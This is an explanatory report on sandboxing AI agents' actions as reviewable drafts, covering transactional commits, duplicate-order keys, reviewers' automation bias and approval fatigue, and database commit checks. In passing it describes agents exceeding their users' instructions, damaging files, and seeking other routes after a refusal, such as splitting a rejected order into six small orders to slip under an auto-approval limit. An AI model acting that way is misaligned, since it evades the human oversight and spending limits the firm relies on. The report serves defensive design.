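In Palantir, a merge action applies a scenario's edits to the main Ontology. An administrator chooses which types of objects and links the action covers and sets "submission criteria" that determine who may run it. If a user doesn't meet the criteria, Palantir doesn't apply the edits, send the action's notifications or make its calls to outside systems.

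Palantir applies all the scenario's edits as a single transaction, so if the plan cancels one order and places another, the Ontology gets both changes or neither. Palantir's usual limits on actions also apply to the merge, so a scenario with very many edits may have to be applied another way.

Merging all the edits is a problem for the buyer because her scenario contains both the change to day 24 and the emergency order. Limiting the merge action to certain object types wouldn't help if the firm stores both as orders. She would need a second scenario that contains only the emergency order.

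The merge action also receives the scenario's identifier, not a fixed list of edits. If a colleague adds an edit after the manager's review, the merge could include it, so the firm should block further edits before the review begins. The list of edited objects contains only each object's type and key, so a program has to fetch the new values separately. Palantir notes that fetching a deleted object may return nothing. The review screen therefore needs to mark deletions and show old values next to new ones.

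The transaction doesn't cover outside systems. A Palantir action can make a *webhook* call, an automatic web request to another system, before it changes the Ontology. Palantir warns that the outside request may succeed while the Ontology changes fail. If the request were an order, the wholesaler would be preparing 720 units that don't appear in the firm's records.

*Safe execution and isolation* describes how Sema4, a platform for business agents, uses *draft volumes*. Each run's file changes go into a separate draft. A reviewer sees the old and new versions and can accept all, some or none of the changes. Terraform can save its plan as a file and later carry out exactly the changes in that file.

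| System | What the draft holds | Who can apply it | Can a reviewer accept part of it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir scenario | Edits to business objects and links | Users who meet the merge action's criteria | No, the merge applies all the edits | Outside systems |
| Sema4 draft volume | Changed project files | A person, or an agent with permission | Yes, file by file | Emails and database writes |
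| GitHub pull request | Changes to code | A person with permission to merge, once the project's approval rules are met | No, not without changing the pull request | Effects of automations |
| Saved Terraform plan | Changes to cloud resources | Anyone with the file and a suitable login | No, it needs a new plan | A record of who approved it |

The pull request is the best model for separating identities, since its rules cover the agent, the person who asked and the reviewer. Terraform is the best model for specifying an exact action, but it leaves approval to the organisation and applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation. It also has no equivalent of Palantir's single transaction, so if the fifth change fails, the first four stay in place.

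Accepting part of a draft is convenient for unrelated files but risky for a business plan. Suppose the draft contains the order for 720 units and a booking for the warehouse space to hold them. If the manager accepts only the order, there may be nowhere to store the goods when they arrive. The agent calculated the expected effect for the whole plan, so it needs to recalculate if the manager accepts only part of it.

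### When a draft has effects of its own

Storing a draft is a write, so one could object that a sandbox that produces drafts isn't read-only. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* labels the tool for creating Gmail drafts as not "read only" and not "idempotent", which means that repeating a call may have a further effect.

The sandbox's promise already has an exception for stored drafts, but only for those that do nothing until somebody commits them. A useful test is whether anyone other than the people who handle drafts could notice the draft, and some drafts fail it.

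Shopify, a platform for online shops, lets a merchant reserve the products in a draft order so that other customers can't buy them, according to its guide *Creating draft orders*. Suppose the buyer's firm has a Shopify shop and 1,200 units in stock, and an agent tests a sale of 200 units to a regular customer by creating a draft order with a reservation. Other customers can now buy only 1,000 units, so the scenario has affected live users even though nobody has approved anything. The reservation is optional in Shopify, but in WooCommerce, another shop platform, opening the checkout page can create a draft order that holds stock for at least 10 minutes, as Kestrel's *Managing WooCommerce inventory reservations with checkout blocks* explains.

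Drafts can also start automations. Many projects on GitHub have *workflows*, programs that run when somebody proposes a change, for example to test it. Some workflows can access passwords or change the project. For the agent's pull requests, GitHub doesn't run the workflows until a person presses a button. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises particular care with changes to the workflow files.

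Waiting for approval slows down testing, and administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the project or obtain its secrets. With write access, the draft's code could change the live project before anyone has read it, even though the agent has no permission to merge.

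Palantir's customers use branches to develop and test applications. By default, an action on a branch doesn't run its webhooks, and the user sees a message explaining this, according to Palantir's *Managing side effects via actions on branches*. Users can make exceptions, for example for a webhook that only reads. This rule is for branches, so a firm that uses scenarios should test whether webhooks stay off there too. It should also test notifications, because actions can email users when somebody applies them, according to Palantir's *Side effects*.

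One kind of notification is necessary, because the manager has to know that a draft is waiting. A separate program should send it, with fixed wording and a limit on the number of messages. Otherwise an agent working through 1,000 scenarios could flood her inbox, or put private data into a message that the mail system forwards outside the firm.

### Inside the live system or in a separate queue

If drafts are kept in the live system, the manager can review the order on a screen she uses every day. The ordering software may catch a withdrawn product number as soon as the agent stores the draft, and committing may take one click. But the sandbox needs some write access to the live system, and the firm has to accept whatever that system does with drafts, including reservations and automations. The draft may also have no place for the assumptions or the base state. Gmail drafts, for instance,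 have fields for recipients, a subject, text and attachments, so the assumptions would have to go in the email itself, where the supplier might read them.

A separate queue can hold all seven items, block later edits and run on its own database, with no live automations attached, but the firm has to build a commit program that translates each draft into a live action. The live system doesn't receive the order until then, so the firm might discover a withdrawn product number only after the manager has approved the order. A dry run by the trusted program could find some of these errors earlier.

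The separate queue is the better default for a strict sandbox, because the firm doesn't have to find out everything its live software does with a draft. If the manager prefers to make final edits in Outlook or the ordering system, the trusted program can create a draft there after her first approval. Her final "send" then counts as approval of the edited version.

### Committing a draft only once

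Suppose the manager presses "commit", the screen freezes and she presses it again. Without protection, the firm might order 1,440 units. The commit program can use the unique key to prevent this:

1. It tries to add D-0381, marked "started", to a table in which each key can appear only once.
2. If the database accepts the key, the program places the order.
3. When the wholesaler confirms, the program changes the mark to "done" and stores the order number.
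4. If the database rejects the key because it is already there, the program places no order and shows the manager the existing entry.

The database has to reject duplicate keys. If the program only checked for the key before adding it, two simultaneous clicks could both pass the check and each create an order.

If a draft changes only the firm's own database, the program can add the key and make the change in one transaction, so either both happen or neither does. An order to a wholesaler can't be part of that transaction. The program might crash just after sending the order, or the confirmation might get lost. The entry then stays at "started", and the firm doesn't know whether it has ordered 720 units or none. A second attempt might bring the total to 1,440.

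The best solution is to send the key with the order. If the wholesaler's system also stores keys, it can recognise the second request as a repeat and return the original confirmation. Many payment services work this way.

If the outside service doesn't accept keys, a person should find out what happened before anyone tries again. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft*, a small vendor's guide to its email tool, gives the same advice: "Never automatically retry an uncertain write." With Outlook, even a successful send returns an empty reply, so the commit program has no message number to store and may need to look in the Sent Items folder. With Palantir's webhooks, if the outside order succeeds but the Ontology changes fail, a user who sees an error and repeats the action may place the order twice.

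An agent that gets no reply when it stores a draft may try again and leave two copies. A key can't prevent this if the same order gets a new key on each attempt, so the trusted program should assign the key before the first attempt and use it for every retry.

The agent might also rerun the scenario the next morning and produce a new draft, with a new key, for the same shortage. To prevent duplicates, the queue can record which problem each draft addresses, here the late delivery, and allow only one open draft per problem, so that the new draft replaces yesterday's. If the manager has already committed yesterday's draft, the new scenario should include the 720 units among the live orders and show no shortage.

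## Whether reviewers catch wrong drafts

A unique key stops the firm from ordering 720 units twice, but if 720 was the wrong number, the purchasing manager has to notice that and reject the draft. Some of the clearest experiments on whether people notice such errors come from medicine, where doctors now review AI-written replies to their patients.

### Doctors and planted errors

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and "send". Four drafts contained serious errors: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on Covid vaccines, overlooked signs of a blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45%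 sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* puts the average miss rate at two thirds, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

The gap between the first two figures means that, for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer checked the whole draft.

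The study was small, and every doctor worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many errors they would have made without them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, has a comparison group, but it tested diagnosis rather than replies to patients. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, and each was given six invented cases. Half could consult correct suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with errors was presumably larger. Nobody had to use the suggestions, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors did.

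Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

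Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because clinicians can often compare the note with their memory of what was said. The purchasing manager has no such memory of the wholesaler's stock. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

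Doctors may ignore drafts instead of trusting them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. Miss rates from simulations therefore don't directly show how many errors reach patients.

Noticing an error protects the live system only if the reviewer then rejects the draft. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they revised their own rating in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and in 17% of those where it was right.

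*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied code review, a long-established practice at software firms, in public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines than reviewers had written on code in early 2024. AI-assisted changes received 36% as many, and other changes 46% as many. The share of changes without signs of AI that received any review stayed at about 80%. The counts can't show whether reviewers are reading less closely or the code needs fewer comments.

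### What an approval rate shows

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's agents produce 200 drafts a day, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. On average, four drafts a day are wrong, reviewers catch 2.4 of them, and the firm acts on the other 1.6. Over 250 working days, that makes 400 wrong actions.

The table varies the share that reviewers catch, assuming that they never reject a correct draft.

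| Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong actions committed per day | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 98.0% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 98.8% |
| 33%, roughly the rate in Biro's study | 2.7 | 99.3% |
| 0% | 4 | 100% |

When most drafts are right, a careful reviewer approves most of them, so the approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who never reads anything differ by only two points.

This matters when interpreting approval rates for coding agents, which ask their users for permission before running certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure alone shows that users are careless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send such requests to a second AI model instead of the user.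 *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted.

Researchers can measure how carefully people review only by testing them on known errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. If reviewers at the firm in the example caught errors at the same rate, the firm would commit about 3.5 of its 4 wrong drafts a day.

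The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests start approving them without scrutiny. It builds up with the number of drafts, unlike automation bias, which can affect even the first draft of the day. The two can reinforce each other because people become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong, according to AHRQ, a US government health research agency. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one, a danger that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions.

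Anthropic used the experiment to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't risking their own projects. But that presumably stayed the same throughout each session, so it doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

A reviewer needs to see what the draft would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could have approved it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, counts previews of the exact changes among the most informative designs, but finds that most commercial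 products show only the raw command.

These findings support showing reviewers the differences, though neither work tested whether this helps them catch more errors. Reviewers also can't spot a bad premise from the difference alone. For example, "Order 720 units" describes the buyer's order exactly, even if 240 of the units in stock are damaged and she needs 960.

Two experiments give only weak support to the idea that listing an agent's assumptions helps reviewers catch wrong drafts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged whether an agent's answers were correct. Each person used both an ordinary record of the agent's steps and a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared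 with 271 with the ordinary record. But accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. People were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that people were reassured by the screen's green ticks, which appeared beside requirements the agent had marked as met, including some it hadn't met.

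In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The group with only the assumption questions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group that got no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with lower accuracy than no questions. A firm should still list the assumptions so that the manager can check them, but it shouldn't expect the list to make her do so.

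A warning aimed at the doubtful drafts did better in a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors reviewed six cases with AI suggestions, three of which were faulty. Half the doctors also saw the AI's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. In the buyer's sandbox, a program could highlight the unconfirmed 720 units at the wholesaler.

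Fewer drafts would also leave more time for each. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 200 drafts would take 15 hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending everything to a tired reviewer can be less safe than sending only a few risky actions. It illustrates this with a reviewer who reads five requests carefully and another who approves a malicious request after hundreds of routine clicks.

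The firm could send the manager only its 20 highest-impact drafts. Suppose three of the day's four wrong drafts are among them, and that with more time she catches 80% of those instead of 60%. She then misses 0.6 high-impact errors a day instead of 1.2, but small errors rise from 0.4 to 1 because she no longer reviews them. The total is still 1.6, but fewer of the errors are serious. This works only if the selection is good, so the agent should have no say in which drafts count as high-impact.

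Claude Code's users seem to review larger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may be requests for a different plan, so the gap is at best weak evidence of closer review.

The firm could at least measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. If it added four faulty drafts a day for 25 days and reviewers caught 60 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The commit program has to refuse these drafts even if somebody approves them. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the experiments above used them to measure attention and didn't test whether they improve it.

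If two approvers each catch 60% of wrong drafts independently, together they miss 16%, and the firm commits 0.64 wrong actions a day instead of 1.6 with one approver. The second approver may help less than this, because two managers who read the same draft can believe the same false assumption, and each can rely on the other to check the draft.

A second reviewer's value depends mostly on how many of the first one's misses it catches, so a different kind of reviewer may add more. Anthropic also gave the 1,053 dangerous commands its testers had reviewed to an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved, but allowed six that the testers had caught. Together they would have caught 943, compared with 143 for the testers alone and 937 for the classifier alone.

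Like human reviewers, AI reviewers can notice a problem and approve the work anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku accepted 28 wrong code changes in one setting, and it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A draft queue could prevent this by blocking approval until someone resolves every defect a reviewer has recorded.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written code reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

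### Committing small actions automatically

If attention is scarce, a firm may want to commit small, reversible actions without asking anyone. Claude Code does this with edits to files inside a project, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them later. Requiring approval for everything can also lead people to remove the checks. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had approved actions automatically, some to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

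Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Even a reversible error can't be undone until somebody notices it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 38 of 152 incidents, agents carried an unnoticed error into later actions. For example, an agent at Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The code was easy to correct, but nobody could make those records private again. In the buyer's firm, a change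 to a product's reorder level takes a second to undo, unless the ordering system has already bought stock because of it.

Small actions can also add up to a large one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for other routes after a refusal. If the firm automatically commits orders below £500 and the manager rejects an agent's £2,880 order for 720 units, the agent could still get all 720 by placing six orders of £480.

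Automatic checks miss things too. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the classifier missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Automatic commitment is easiest to defend for actions that somebody has a chance to undo before any other system acts on them. An order to a wholesaler doesn't meet this condition, whatever its size, because the wholesaler may ship the goods before anyone looks at the order. For actions that are committed automatically, the firm should cap the daily total as well as the size of each action, and have people inspect a random sample afterwards.

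## When live data change before a draft is committed

A manager who reads a draft carefully can still place the wrong order if the data change before the draft is committed. The 720-unit draft in the stock example uses figures from the close of day 0. Suppose a colleague orders 500 units elsewhere on day 1, to arrive before the stock runs out. The firm now needs only 220 more. If the manager commits the draft unchanged, the firm buys 500 units too many, at a cost of £2,000.

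Suppose instead that the colleague orders nothing and somebody merely corrects the supplier's phone number. The live data have still changed, but the firm still needs 720 units, and sending the draft back would waste the manager's time. A *commit check* tests whether a draft is still valid when the commit program applies it. A good one would stop the draft in the first case and let it through in the second.

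### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks a fact, and the fact changes before the program acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks for AI agents, such as handling email and bank payments, and judged that 56 of them could go wrong this way. In an example from *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent decides where to click on the Forbes home page, an advertisement loads over that spot while the model is still working, and the click opens the advertisement.

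The gap lasts seconds for those agents, but a draft may wait for days. The commit program can shorten the gap, but not close it, by checking the data again just before it writes. Lilienthal and Hong joined pairs of tool calls so that the model did no work between them, which cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Jiang and colleagues had a program check the page immediately before each click, which left a gap of about a tenth of a second. The colleague's order can still arrive in that gap, after the commit program has found no other order and before it places its own.

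Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much the remaining gap between the check and the write matters. When they timed other programs' changes to fall inside the gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes came at random moments, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check led to unsafe writes. Without any check, 66% of attempts in one busy setting were unsafe. A late check is therefore much better than none, but a database can close the gap completely for its own records with very little overhead.

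### Three commit checks

To close the gap, the database has to perform the check and the write as a single step. Suppose the firm keeps one purchasing record for each product. The record holds the supplier's phone number, the number of extra units due by day 15, and a version number that rises by one whenever anybody changes the record. When the agent read it, the extra units were 0 and the version was 17. The commit program could use any of three checks:

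- Block the draft if anything in the system has changed. The database keeps a counter that rises with every change.
- Block the draft if the record that the agent read has a new version.
- Block the draft only if a stated condition no longer holds. Here the condition is that no extra units are due by day 15.

| Change while the draft waits | Anything changed | New version | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
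| A colleague orders 500 units | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Somebody corrects the supplier's phone number | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Somebody changes another product's price | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

All three stop the harmful change, but only the third ignores both harmless ones. In SQL, the commit program can write it as a *conditional update*:

```sql
UPDATE purchasing
SET    extra_units = extra_units + 720
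WHERE  product = 'P-204'
  AND  extra_units = 0;
```

If no extra units are due, the database changes one record and reports that count to the commit program. If the colleague's 500 units are already there, it changes nothing and reports zero, which means the draft is blocked. If her update is still in progress, the database makes the commit program's update wait. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the database then tests the condition again on the changed record, so the program can't act on the old figure. The other two checks can take the same form, with a version number or the system counter in place of the last line.

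The order goes to a wholesaler, outside the database, so the program claims the 720 units before sending it. It records them as due in the same transaction as the key that prevents double commitment, then sends the order. A colleague who tries to order after that will find 720 extra units already due. If the wholesaler refuses the order, the program removes the 720 units from the record. This works only if everyone's orders go through the same record. None of the three checks will catch an order that the colleague places by telephone and enters the next day.

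In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) call any new version of the data a *version conflict*. It is also a *decision conflict* if it removes a reason for the action. In their example, an agent proposes a refund of £80 when the limit is £100. If the limit drops to £90, there is only a version conflict, but there is also a decision conflict if the limit drops to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund.

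### How the checks compare in tests

Zheng and colleagues compared the three checks on sixteen system administration operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file that nothing refers to, and disabling a former employee's account. Each operation has written conditions. Granting someone a role, for instance, requires that an approval exists, that the requester is authorised, and that the person does not already have the role.

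The researchers paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one pair, an agent plans to promote a dataset snapshot to live use after seeing that it passed validation at version 17. The version then rises to 18, either because the snapshot fails validation, which is the harmful case, or because an audit number changes, which is harmless. The researchers added a second kind of harmless change, a note in a separate monitoring table, which leaves the version at 17.

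The main test ran on a PostgreSQL database and used no language model. A script proposed the correct action every time, and a second program timed its change to fall in the gap before the action was committed. Each check went through 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none. A separate program evaluated the results from the database's log.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
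|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Anything changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| New version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Stated condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% follows from the design of the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 touched the record the agent had read, and the version check blocked exactly those. A firm's figure will depend on how often people edit its records in ways that don't matter. In a separate test with sixteen programs making changes at random moments, the version check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

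The condition check had a safe completion rate of 74.4%, or 2,620 of 3,520 trials. It completed all 1,920 trials in which no harmful change occurred. The scoring also credits 700 trials with a harmful change in which the record ended up in a valid state for another reason, such as the other program having already done the job. In the remaining 900 trials, the check correctly blocked the draft and the task stayed undone.

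The researchers also collected 3,456 proposals from three small language models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and replayed them under every check. The checks ranked in the same order as before, with safe completion rates of 34.1%, 41.7% and 73.3%.

The replay exposed a fault that the scripted trials could not. A version check compares a record's current version number with the one the agent saw. When the check took the latter number from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the program that supplied the data recorded it. For example, a model may be given version 17 but write 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then raises the record to version 18, the numbers match and the check passes. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied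 the number correctly, and their unsafe-write rates were at most 1.1%.

A leading model would probably copy a number more reliably than these, so the 4.9% is a poor guide to current commercial agents. The problem is easy to fix in any case, because the trusted program that builds the draft can record the version along with the rest of the base state. The results for the checks themselves depend much less on the model. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, gave similar results in a simulator.

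A more serious limit is that the researchers scripted the changes and wrote both the conditions and the program that judged the outcomes. The zeros in the table show that the checks work when the conditions are complete, but a firm that writes its own conditions may leave some out.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues tested this with five hazards that their conditions didn't mention:

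- A file gains a new reference just before its deletion.
- An approval expires before the agent grants the role.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Another program starts replacing the same login credential.
- The quota for extra computing workers runs out.

The condition check let all five through in every trial. The two cruder checks stopped three of them because those changes altered the record. They missed the new reference and the exhausted quota because those changes were in other tables, which neither the version number nor the system counter covered.

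The buyer's conditional update has the same weakness. Suppose the stock figure is in a separate record, and a recount again finds 240 damaged units. The extra units are still 0, so the update goes through, although the firm now needs 960 units. A version check on the stock record would not help, because every sale changes that record, and at 80 sales a day the draft would rarely stay valid for half an hour.

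A better condition uses the shortfall, which is the expected sales up to day 24 minus the stock and any extra units due. Normal sales don't change it. At the close of day 1, the firm expects to sell 80 units a day for 23 more days, or 1,840, and has 1,120 in stock, so the shortfall is still 720. The recount raises it to 960, and the colleague's order lowers it to 220. The commit program could require a shortfall between 700 and 740, which leaves room for a slightly busy or quiet day.

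Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when the record of what a decision depends on is incomplete. When they randomly removed the one link that mattered from 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, the system wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases. They suggest that when it is unclear which data a decision depended on, the system should assume it was everything the agent read. Their system rechecks the conditions whenever it finds a new version, which is a sensible compromise between the version check and the condition check. But it can't recheck a condition that nobody wrote down, so if an important record changes and no condition covers it, the safe choice is to block the commit.

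### When two drafts conflict

The shortfall condition depends on two records, and a check on one record can miss a change in the other. Lyu and colleagues scheduled a case in which the refund limit changed between the check and the refund. A version check on the order alone allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions, because the limit was stored in a different record. When the database also checked the version of the limit, it rejected the refund all 100 times.

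Two drafts can conflict even if neither changes a record that the other uses. Suppose the purchasing budget has £4,000 left. The draft for 720 units costs £2,880, and another agent's draft buys 400 units of a different product for £1,600. The budget covers either draft alone, but together they cost £4,480, which is £480 over budget.

If the firm stores the remaining budget as one figure, a conditional update can handle this. The first commit subtracts £2,880 on condition that at least £2,880 is left. That leaves £1,120, which is less than the £1,600 the second commit needs, so the second commit fails. But many systems work out the remaining budget by adding up the orders. Two commit programs running at the same moment can each add up the existing orders, get £4,000 as the remaining budget and insert a new order. Neither has altered a record that the other read, so no version number has changed.

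Database researchers call this *write skew*. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) illustrates it with two on-call doctors, at least one of whom must stay on call. Both ask to leave, and two doctors are still listed as on call when each request is checked. The requests change different records, so both succeed, leaving nobody on call.

Running both purchases as *serializable* transactions prevents this. The database guarantees that the result of a group of such transactions matches some order of running them one at a time. No such order allows both purchases, because the first to run would leave either £1,120 or £2,400, too little for the other. PostgreSQL lets both transactions start, each with its own fixed view of the data, and keeps track of what they read. Each transaction added up the orders without seeing the other's purchase, so each would have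 to come before the other. That is impossible, so PostgreSQL cancels one of them with an error message that suggests a retry, as an example on PostgreSQL's wiki shows. On the retry, the program's total includes the other purchase, so it refuses the draft.

PostgreSQL checks for a pattern that appears in every such contradiction but also in some harmless cases, so it sometimes cancels a transaction unnecessarily. In their benchmarks, Ports and Grittner found that serializable transactions reduced performance by less than 7% compared with the next weaker setting. However, a firm has to switch them on, because PostgreSQL defaults to a weaker level of isolation between transactions. Of the four levels listed in its documentation, only the serializable level rules out this kind of conflict. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on an Amazon database, reports that few customers of Amazon's Aurora service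 choose that level for live applications. The database it describes doesn't offer the serializable level, and its designers advise customers to make conflicting transactions write to the same record, as the single budget figure does.

Zheng and colleagues tried to fix an unsafe file deletion by checking a second table for new references. The check worked when the reference was already there, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding the reference at that moment. When both programs had to lock the file's record first, none of the 100 deletions was unsafe. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

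Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show how far many agents acting at once can exceed a budget. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. About 80 went through when the system checked the budget separately from making each transfer, compared with exactly 50 when it protected the check and the transfer together.

When a draft waits for a person's approval, rechecking the budget afterward prevents overspending but may waste the approval. In Peng and Wu's test of delayed approvals, a competing transfer always used up the budget first, so rechecking rejected every approved transfer. Reserving the money while the person decided let them all go through. But in a read-only sandbox, reserving money for an unapproved draft would affect live users, just as reserving stock does, and an agent with enough drafts could freeze the whole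 budget. The commit program can safely reserve the money after the manager approves and hold it until the order goes out.

### Expiry, recomputation and a second review

A firm can limit the damage from old drafts by letting them expire, recomputing the scenario, or returning the draft to its reviewer.

| Response | After the colleague orders 500 units | After the phone number changes | Main drawback |
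|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry at the close of day 2 | Allows 720 units until then | Allows 720 units until then | Misses changes before the deadline |
| Recomputing the scenario | Produces a draft for 220 units | Produces the same draft for 720 units | A changed draft needs new approval |
| Returning the draft | The manager decides again | The manager decides again, for no reason | Uses the manager's attention |

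Expiry is the simplest approach, but a single time limit rarely suits every kind of draft. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to computers. The share of correctly approved actions that were no longer acceptable eight steps later ranged from 3.4% to 24.7%.

They then set each approval's lifetime by dividing its distance from the limit by the recent rate of change. For example, if the buyer's draft can tolerate a change of 60 units in the shortfall, and the shortfall has been changing by about 20 units a day, the draft expires after three days. This method reduced the failures to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it also matched the average performance of a system with no expiry, whereas a fixed deadline made performance worse. The researchers measured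 this trade-off in only one of the five simulators, and note that a sudden change can invalidate an approval before it expires. The colleague's order is such a change, because it moves the shortfall by 500 units at once. Expiry is therefore useful for clearing out forgotten drafts, but it can't replace a commit check.

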